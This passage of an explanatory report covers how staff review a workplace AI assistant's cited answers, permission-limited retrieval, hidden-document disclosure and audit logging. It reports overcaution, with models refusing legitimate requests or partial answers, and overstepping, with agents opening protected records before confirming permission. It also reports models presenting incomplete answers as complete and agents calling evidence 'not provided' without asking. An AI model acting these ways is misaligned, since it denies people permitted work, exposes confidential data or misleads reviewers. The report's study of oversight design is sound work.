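For the full article, this is 0.5 + (0.857 − 0.715) ÷ 0.6, or about 74%. The last two columns of the table are calculated this way and are not figures from the paper.

| Evidence | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
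|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | About 74% | About 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | About 81% | About 16% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | About 41% | About 2% |

Irons and colleagues analysed the wrong answers separately, and their results agree with this order. The explanation group did significantly worse than the other two, by 1.78 standard deviations compared with the passages group and 1.18 compared with the full-article group.

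Overall accuracy looked similar because the groups made different mistakes. People with the explanation approved nearly everything, and approving an answer is usually correct when 70% of the answers are right. People with the passages caught more errors but also rejected about one good answer in six, perhaps because the three paragraphs didn't always contain enough to confirm the answer. A company that measured only its reviewers' overall accuracy would miss this difference.

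The explanation also increased people's trust in the AI that had produced the answers. Those who saw the explanation rated that AI 5.4 out of 7 for trust, compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other groups, though they trusted the explanation itself no more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages.

### A report with 40 claims

Suppose Priya's assistant writes a report on her company's suppliers with 40 cited claims, four of them wrong. The number of errors she can expect to catch is:

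errors caught = wrong claims × share of citations opened × share caught once opened

If she opens every citation and sees the relevant passages, she should catch about three errors (4 × 1 × 0.81). If she opens only a tenth of them, roughly the rate at which Ding's participants checked, she should catch about 0.3 (4 × 0.1 × 0.81). The table applies the rates from the CSIRO experiment to each kind of evidence. Its last column assumes she has ten minutes and checks as many claims as she can.

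| Evidence | Caught if she checks all 40 | Caught if she checks 4 | Caught in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 2.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Three passages | 3.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Model's explanation | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

With a tenth of the citations opened at random, the chance that she catches none of the four errors is about 71%, even with the passages:

(1 − 0.1 × 0.81)⁴ ≈ 0.71

How many errors a reviewer catches depends far more on how many citations she opens than on whether she sees the passages or the full article. In ten minutes she could review about 24 claims with explanations or 18 with passages, but she would still catch fewer errors with explanations.

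Checking every claim with the passages would also take Priya about 22 minutes, and she would wrongly reject five or six of the 36 sound claims, each of which someone would then have to look into.

These are illustrations, and real rates could be quite different. The participants in the CSIRO experiment were members of the public with no stake in the result, and the articles were short and written for general readers. A procurement specialist might do better, but a 60-page contract is harder to check than a news article.

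The errors were also artificial. The researchers had a model write "plausible but incorrect answers", and some were easy to spot, such as one that placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada. A clause from an old draft that differs from the signed version by one number would be much harder to notice. Errors were also three times as common in the experiment as in Priya's report, and people may pay less attention when nearly everything they check is correct.

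For simple facts, such as a location, the kind of evidence made no significant difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with the explanation. They were also more accurate than people with the passages, but that difference was not statistically significant. This makes sense because three paragraphs may leave out an exception or a list item. If the assistant summarises all the conditions for leaving a contract, Priya should probably read the whole termination section.

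### Trained reviewers and real documents

Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from legal work. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that the researchers built for a Los Angeles court, whose staff review debt claims when the defendant hasn't responded. Staff have to confirm, for example, that the documents prove when the debtor last made a payment. The files average about 55 pages, and staff spend around four minutes on each. The researchers sampled 188 judgments that the court had granted and found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused them.

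Like Kabra and colleagues' method, the assistant extracts quotations and checks them against the file before it writes anything. The reviewer sees a recommendation on whether the case meets a requirement, a short explanation, and the quotations, each linked to its source page.

In a controlled trial, 66 law students reviewed cases with or without the assistant. Those who had it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster. The biggest gains came on tasks that required searching many pages, such as finding the date of the last payment, where accuracy rose from 78% to 88%. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right.

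This task is closer to Priya's work than a quiz is, but the study doesn't isolate the effect of citations, because the comparison group had no assistant. The students also had up to ten minutes per case and a checklist of requirements, which may have made both groups more careful than busy court staff.

Even experienced professionals can rely too much on AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced ones from 79.7% to 19.8%. The radiologists had no citations to check, and the first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them a reason to trust the rest.

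More detailed evidence doesn't always change what professionals do. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) asked 26 researchers at NASA to edit AI-written text about Mars missions. Each researcher used an ordinary interface with citations for one task. For another, they used a system that split answers into separate claims, matched the claims with evidence and marked the unsupported ones. The detailed system lowered their trust in the AI from 4.2 to 3.7 out of 7, but they changed no more of the text than they did with the ordinary interface.

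More than half of the participants mentioned a lack of time, because the researchers had suggested about 20 minutes per task and the software was slow. One said, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". The study measured how much text people changed, not whether they corrected the errors, so a few well-chosen edits would have counted as heavy reliance. Still, a reviewer can become more suspicious of an assistant and accept its work anyway.

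Little direct evidence exists about assistants that companies provide. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to such systems, including tools that answer employees' questions, and reports that field studies are rare. It separates scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). Nearly all the studies it covers measured reliance, but few measured scepticism or verification. A company therefore can't tell from most of this research whether an employee who acts on a wrong answer had no doubts, had doubts but didn't check, or checked and missed the error, and each of these problems calls for a different remedy.

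### Errors that leave no trace in the answer

A reviewer who opens every citation can still miss what the assistant left out. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, notes that a reviewer can check a false statement against the record, but nothing in the answer shows that a fact is missing. It argues that a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work.

Priya's exit fee is an error of this kind, because checking the citation to the signed contract would not reveal that the fee was later reduced. Omissions are also common. The best agent in the T-Tech tests left out nearly half of the expected facts.

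A checklist can expose some gaps with less effort than redoing all the work, which would defeat the purpose of the assistant. Priya's checklist might include the question "Has anyone changed this contract since it was signed?" If the answer isn't in the report, she can ask the legal department, which may know about documents she isn't allowed to open.

### Designing the review

The simplest improvement is to show the supporting passage beside each claim, so reviewers don't have to search a long file for it. The CSIRO results and the court trial both support this. Worledge and colleagues also cite an experiment by Nielsen and others with 206 law students. Highlighting the important parts of a legal complaint cut the time needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. The passage should show whether the document is a draft and link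 to the full document, since reviewers will sometimes need the surrounding text.

The design has to stay simple, because the NASA researchers found the more detailed system cluttered and harder to use. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes an alternative in which readers expand a citation in steps, first to an excerpt and then to the evidence behind it. In a lab study, people who used it wrote substantially better revisions of AI-generated claims, with about the same effort as people who used a chatbot to ask questions about the papers.

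Review software should keep a model's explanation separate from the evidence. If a reviewer sees "The contract clearly supports this figure" above the clause itself, she may never read the clause. The software could show her the passage first and reveal the explanation only after she has decided. Irons and colleagues suggest testing explanations that present the case for and against an answer. Such explanations have reduced over-reliance in other research but not eliminated it.

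Blanchard and colleagues found weak and mixed evidence for general warnings such as "AI can make mistakes." Telling people where a particular system tends to fail looks more promising. For example, if a company's own tests showed that its assistant often confuses drafts with signed contracts, it might warn staff about that error.

Reviewers also need help deciding where to start. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) observes that citations give people access to the sources but don't show which statements are most likely to be wrong. An automatic checker could flag doubtful claims even if it isn't reliable enough to approve them, though reviewers might then pay too little attention to the claims it doesn't flag.

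The likelihood of an error is only half of the question, because some errors cost far more than others. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the exit fee is wrong by £80,000, and a 20% chance that the date of the final invoice is wrong, which would lead to a £500 late charge. The expected losses are:

0.05 × £80,000 = £4,000

0.20 × £500 = £100

Priya should check the fee first, even though the date is four times as likely to be wrong. If she has time to check only four of the 40 claims, she should choose the ones that could do the most damage if wrong, such as amounts, deadlines and legal obligations, instead of the first four on the page.

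In the workplace survey, 87 respondents noted that telling people to check AI output doesn't specify who should check it or how much checking is enough. If Priya assumes that her manager will check the report, and her manager assumes that she already has, they may both skip the sources. A company could name one reviewer for each report and list the claims that person must verify.

A company could also measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known errors in test reports, as the CSIRO researchers did. If reviewers caught 12 out of 20, the estimated catch rate would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. With 100 planted errors, the margin would fall to about 10 points. The test reports would have to stay out of the assistant's index, or the assistant might later cite the planted errors as facts.

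## What happens when the two controls are used together

Both controls can work as intended and still leave Priya with the wrong exit fee. The permission check removes document B, and the citation takes her to the £200,000 clause in document A, with no sign that anything is missing.

### A correct citation for an out-of-date fee

In *Partial Evidence Bench*, Tallam (2026) calls this problem "authorization-limited evidence" and offers a test for it. The test has 72 invented tasks about acquisitions, audits and security incidents, each with six documents. In 58 of the tasks, permissions hide information needed for the full answer. For example, the visible documents on a deal involving a company called Westbridge MedTech support going ahead with caution, but a restricted memo describes an uninsured liability that should stop the deal.

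The main measure is how often a system presents an incomplete answer as a complete one:

unsafe rate = incomplete tasks answered as if complete, with no correct report of the gap ÷ all incomplete tasks

Tallam wrote a simple program that always answered from the visible documents and never mentioned a gap, and it had an unsafe rate of 100%. Because the program was designed to behave that way, the figure is weak evidence about real assistants. Among the five language models tested, Claude Haiku had an unsafe rate of 29% on the acquisition tasks, GPT-4o had a rate of 5%, and the other three scored zero. All five scored zero on the audit tasks. Haiku also scored zero on the security tasks, but it refused to answer in 21% of the cases where a partial answer was allowed.

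Priya's assistant might do worse than the tested models because they were given a hint. Each task included a tracker document, and the one in the Westbridge example states that restricted material is excluded. If a filter silently removes document B, Priya's assistant gets no such notice.

Telling the assistant to admit when it lacks information probably wouldn't help much either. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave three small models that instruction. They answered at most 3% of questions when the passages lacked the answer, but 41.6% when one passage supported a wrong answer. In 63% of those latter answers, the models repeated the planted error. Document A is more like the misleading passage, because it answers Priya's question clearly and completely.

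Setiawan also asked each model the question again without any passages, and withheld the answer if the two replies conflicted. This cut the 41.6% figure to 13.3% but also discarded many correct answers. The check accepted the passage when a model had no confident answer of its own. Priya's exit fee is unpublished, so the check would probably accept the £200,000 figure.

Wrong answers usually come with citations, too. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) found 64 wrong answers among 3,000 that the assistant CustomGPT.ai gave to ordinary questions, and 98% of the wrong answers cited sources.

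Wider access would not necessarily fix the problem. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who asks whether a software flaw has been fixed. In a collection of 2,300 documents, the search found the original report of the flaw but ranked the later notice of the fix 420th, because the notice used different words. The emails in document B could be just as hard to find, even for someone with permission to open them.

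A company could tell the two causes apart by having the head of legal, who has access to all four documents, ask Priya's question. If the answer is £120,000, permissions caused her error. If it is £200,000 again, the search probably missed the emails. Someone with full access could repeat this for 100 common questions. If 12 answers changed, staff would be getting incomplete answers to about 12% of these questions. The finance director could then add a one-line note of the current fee to the contract folder and keep the rest of the thread private. No study here has tested this approach.

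### Whether to mention restricted documents

The assistant could instead warn Priya that "a restricted document may affect this answer". She would then probably call the legal department and learn the right fee. But the same warning could help her discover things the company wants to keep secret.

Imagine that the company has corrected the permission list on the warehouse plan, so only directors can open it. Priya thinks there is a 10% chance that such a plan exists, and she asks the assistant whether the warehouse is closing. Suppose the warning appears 90% of the time if there is a plan and 5% of the time if there isn't. Once she sees it, the chance that a plan exists is:

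(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.67

One question has raised her estimate from 10% to 67%, and she can ask about every other site in the same way.

A citation's title can reveal confidential information even if the user can't open the source. For example, a user who sees the title "Warehouse closure: redundancy terms" could infer that a warehouse is closing and jobs are being cut. Glean, which sells an assistant for searching company data, says its citations won't typically refer to sources the user can't access. But a citation and its title may stay in a user's history after the user loses access to the source.

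The same difficulty arises under British freedom-of-information law. The ICO, the regulator, advises public bodies that merely confirming or denying that they hold a record can disclose protected information. In such cases they may refuse to do either, even if they hold nothing. They have to do this consistently, because if a body denied having records whenever it had none, people would take any refusal to comment as a yes. The Greater London Authority used this approach when someone asked whether the mayor had an official car, because either answer could have helped an attacker. The same reasoning applies to a company's internal assistant, although the law doesn't govern it.

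Software companies differ on whether to reveal that a restricted item exists. GitHub answers unauthorised requests for a private code repository with "404 Not Found" instead of "403 Forbidden", to avoid confirming that the repository exists. This can confuse legitimate users, and GitHub's help page has an entry for people who get the message about something they know is there. JFrog's *Hide Existence of Unauthorized Resources* describes a product that reveals a protected item's existence by default but has a setting to hide it.

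Priya's company has three main options.

| Approach | What Priya learns about hidden documents | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing | She may treat £200,000 as final |
| The same notice on every answer | Nothing | She may soon stop reading it |
| A request to the document's owner | Whatever the owner chooses to tell her | It takes the owner's time, and she has to wait |

A notice on every answer might read, "This answer uses only documents you can open. Other documents may change it." Because the notice appears whether or not a hidden document exists, Priya's estimate stays at 10%. But Tallam argues that general disclaimers are weak because they don't identify the affected claim or suggest what to do next.

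The software could make the notice more useful by basing it on the question instead of on the hidden files. Every question about a contract price could produce the line "Ask legal whether anyone has amended this contract." Priya would get a specific instruction, and the line wouldn't reveal whether an amendment exists because it would also appear for contracts that had never been amended. This seems the best default for her company, although that judgment is based on reasoning about the design, not on a test.

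The assistant can also reveal that restricted material exists if it offers to send a request to the owner only when it has found some. It should offer to send one for every contract question and direct it to the legal department, which Priya already knows is responsible for the contract. At three minutes each, 200 requests a month would take legal staff ten hours.

Software should make the offer automatically, because agents often don't ask for what they lack. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 2,500 runs in which agents held different information and could message each other. An agent's decision to contact another depended mainly on whether its instructions named the documents the other held. In a competition case, one agent reported that an expert's report was "not provided", although another agent had it and the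 first had never asked. The researchers relied partly on automated tagging and don't claim to have measured how common each failure is.

### A reviewer who cannot open the source

Suppose the head of legal asks the assistant for a note on the exit fee. The note correctly gives the fee as £120,000 and cites documents A and B. The head of legal wants Priya's manager to check the note, but the manager works in procurement and can't open B. He can see that the note cites B, but he can't check whether B supports the figure.

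A support note by chris_khalife (2026), *Qlik Answers Documentation Assistant source error*, describes users of an assistant from the data company Qlik who got an answer but saw "Cannot access the source" when they tried to check it. The note is evidence that this problem occurs, but it doesn't show how often. Removing the permission check from the links would be a poor solution, because anyone who received an answer could then open every document it cites. Glean's rule that citations "never grant new access" is safer.

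The company could choose a reviewer with equal access. This is the simplest solution where a whole team shares the same files, but it fails here because only the head of legal, who asked for the note, can open both A and B. Tighter permissions make it harder to find an independent reviewer.

The finance director could also give Priya's manager access to the thread until the end of the day. He could then check the fee in context, but he would also see everything else the two executives wrote, and would still know it after his access expired. The access should not extend to his AI assistant, which might otherwise use the thread to answer his unrelated questions.

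The finance director could also approve an extract, such as the two sentences that set the new fee, with their date. The manager would learn only what he needed, but he would have to trust that the extract was complete. If it left out a later message limiting the lower fee to notices given before July, he could approve a misleading note. The finance director should read the rest of the thread for conditions before approving an extract. An agent should not choose the extract alone, since Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents tended to paste in raw files, including private details, when a single fact was enough.

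| Reviewer's access | What the manager sees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Equal access | Nothing new, if he already has it | There may be no independent person who qualifies |
| Temporary access | The whole thread | He learns more than the review requires |
| Approved extract | Two sentences and a date | The owner spends time on it and may omit a condition |

This comparison is based on how permissions work, since none of the studies described here tested the three options. For a single figure, an extract is probably enough. If the note interpreted a long negotiation, the manager would need the whole thread, so the company should give him temporary access or find another reviewer.

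### What a log should hold

When something goes wrong, the company needs a record of what the assistant did. Microsoft automatically logs each Copilot interaction for companies that have auditing turned on. Each log entry identifies the user, the time, the application and the files that Copilot accessed, with their sensitivity labels. It can also record whether a policy blocked a file and whether the software detected prompt injection. To trace a wrong fee, an investigator would also need a link from each statement in the answer to its source, which is not among the common fields that Microsoft lists.

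*AGL-1* (Sure, 2026) proposes that a retrieval record should include the query, the identity of the user or agent, the version of each source, and the reason for allowing or refusing access. Sure did not test this proposal. A fuller entry for Priya's question might look like this.

| Field | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Person, agent and time | Priya, through the procurement assistant, 9 June, 10:42 | Shows who asked and which software acted |
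| Question | "What would it cost to leave this contract early?" | Shows what she wanted to know |
| Retrieved | A (signed version), C (draft 3) and D | Shows what reached the model |
| Refused | B, because she is not on its permission list | Explains what was missing |
| Cited | Fee of £200,000, linked to the clause in A | Lets an investigator check the claim |
| Answer and readers | Full text, shown to Priya only | Shows who may have learned what |
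| Software | Versions of the model, index and access rules | Helps someone repeat the search |
| Review | Reviewer's name, date and decision | Shows who checked it |

If news of the warehouse closure spread, the company could search the log to see who had received answers that used document D. If Priya reported the wrong fee, the entry would show that her permissions had kept B out.

However, the "refused" field is complete only if the software searches all passages before filtering them by permission. A safer system that searches only permitted passages never finds B, so it has no refusal to record. To find B, an authorised investigator would have to run the question again with wider access.

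The log should also cover every document an agent reads, even if nothing from it appears in the answer. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested agents on 100 pairs of simulated workplaces in which company rules allowed a request in one and forbade it in the other. The best of 11 model configurations handled both correctly in 59.8% of pairs. Where the rules forbade the request, in 78.3% of violations the agent opened protected information before establishing that it was allowed to. An agent could open that information and then correctly refuse the request, so a log of its answers would not show the violation.

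A detailed log is a sensitive document. Priya's entry reveals that her company may leave a supplier and that a restricted document about it exists. Other entries might contain an employee's question about how to report a manager for harassment. Microsoft captures prompts and responses, and administrators can view them with its tools. The company should apply least privilege to the log as well, for example by letting technical staff see times and error codes but requiring a second person's approval to read questions and answers. It should also keep the log out of the assistant's index.

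Companies have to compromise on how long they keep the log. Microsoft keeps its records of other vendors' AI products for 180 days, so a company that discovered a leak after seven months might find no record of it. But keeping every question for years would give an intruder more to steal.

Investigators also need to trust that nobody has altered the log. Booth and colleagues list tamper-proof records of agents' actions among their open questions. One established method is to give each entry a hash, a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code:

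hashₙ = H(entryₙ, hashₙ₋₁)

If someone changes an old entry, the later codes no longer match. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the company should store the latest code somewhere else.

### Finding a staff policy

Every employee may read the company's parental leave policy. To answer a question about it, the assistant can use a service account limited to a library of current policies, with old versions stored elsewhere. Missing permissions should rarely cause an error, because every employee can read the whole library.

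This kind of question is also the easiest to answer. In tests by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 83.3% of questions that depended on a single text record, compared with 27.5% of those that needed several images. About one in six answers to the single-record questions was still wrong, so the employee should open the cited policy before acting on it. Having a second person review every answer would cost more than most mistakes do.

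Employees should not rely on the assistant to decide how a policy applies to a disputed case, such as whether someone's illness justifies an exception. If the assistant finds no current policy, it should refer them to a person instead of answering based on what companies usually do.

### Preparing a contract summary

For a contract summary, the assistant should act with the user's permissions and read only the files on that contract, including amendments and related correspondence. Someone who can open all those files should check every amount, deadline and obligation. If Priya prepares the summary, the head of legal would do this check.

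This check is still necessary when the system has full access. When Lee and colleagues asked what a value had been at a particular time or how it had changed, GPT-5.6 Sol answered correctly only 56.1% of the time, even with fifty records from a collection with no access limits. Questions about a contract that has changed twice are of this kind.

The assistant may also have evidence for some parts of a summary and none for others. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) points out that earlier tests score one answer per question, but a partly covered question requires a model to answer some parts and decline others. A fixed template could help by giving the fee, notice period, renewal date and amendments a line each. If the assistant found no amendments, it would write "None found in the files you can open. Confirm with legal," whether or not document B existed.

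Priya can use such a summary to prepare for a meeting. She should not use it to give notice or agree a payment until legal has confirmed the terms. She should ask a lawyer instead of the assistant if the contract is in dispute, or if nobody who can see the later correspondence is available to check the summary.

### Answering a question about personnel

An employee who asks how much leave he has left needs one number from his own record. The assistant can fetch it with his permissions, and he can check it against the HR system. Questions about other people are much riskier, because even the existence of a record may be confidential.

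In June 2015, the British regulator agreed in *Guildford Borough Council* that the council could refuse to confirm or deny that it held information about its head of planning's departure, since either answer would reveal personal data. It reached the same conclusion that month when someone asked the Financial Ombudsman Service about grievances against four managers. Similarly, if Priya asks whether anyone has complained about a colleague, the assistant should reply that it doesn't answer questions about individual employees and direct her to HR. It should give this reply before it searches, and use the same words whether or not anyone has complained.

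The company should keep personnel files out of the general assistant. An HR officer could use a separate assistant that opens only the case assigned to that officer. Software outside the model should enforce this limit, because models make mistakes about which requests to allow. In Zhao and Lin's tests, two versions of Gemini 4 opened protected records too early in about a third of the forbidden cases, while two versions of GPT-6.2 refused between 31.8% and 45.2% of legitimate requests.

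Clear instructions can still help. On 12 tasks with restricted records, Zhao and Lin told four models which checks to make, without revealing whether those checks would pass. The models' success rates, which had ranged from 30.6% to 86.1%, all rose to at least 97.2%. An HR assistant's instructions could require it to confirm that the officer is assigned to a case before opening the file.

Before anyone relies on a summary, a second HR officer with access to the same case should read the source documents, not just the cited passages. "She was late on 12 occasions" could be accurate but omit the medical appointments that explain why. A citation can show where a fact came from, but the employee may have an explanation that nobody has written down. The company should not use the assistant to recommend whether to discipline or dismiss someone, or to guess who is ill or about to resign.
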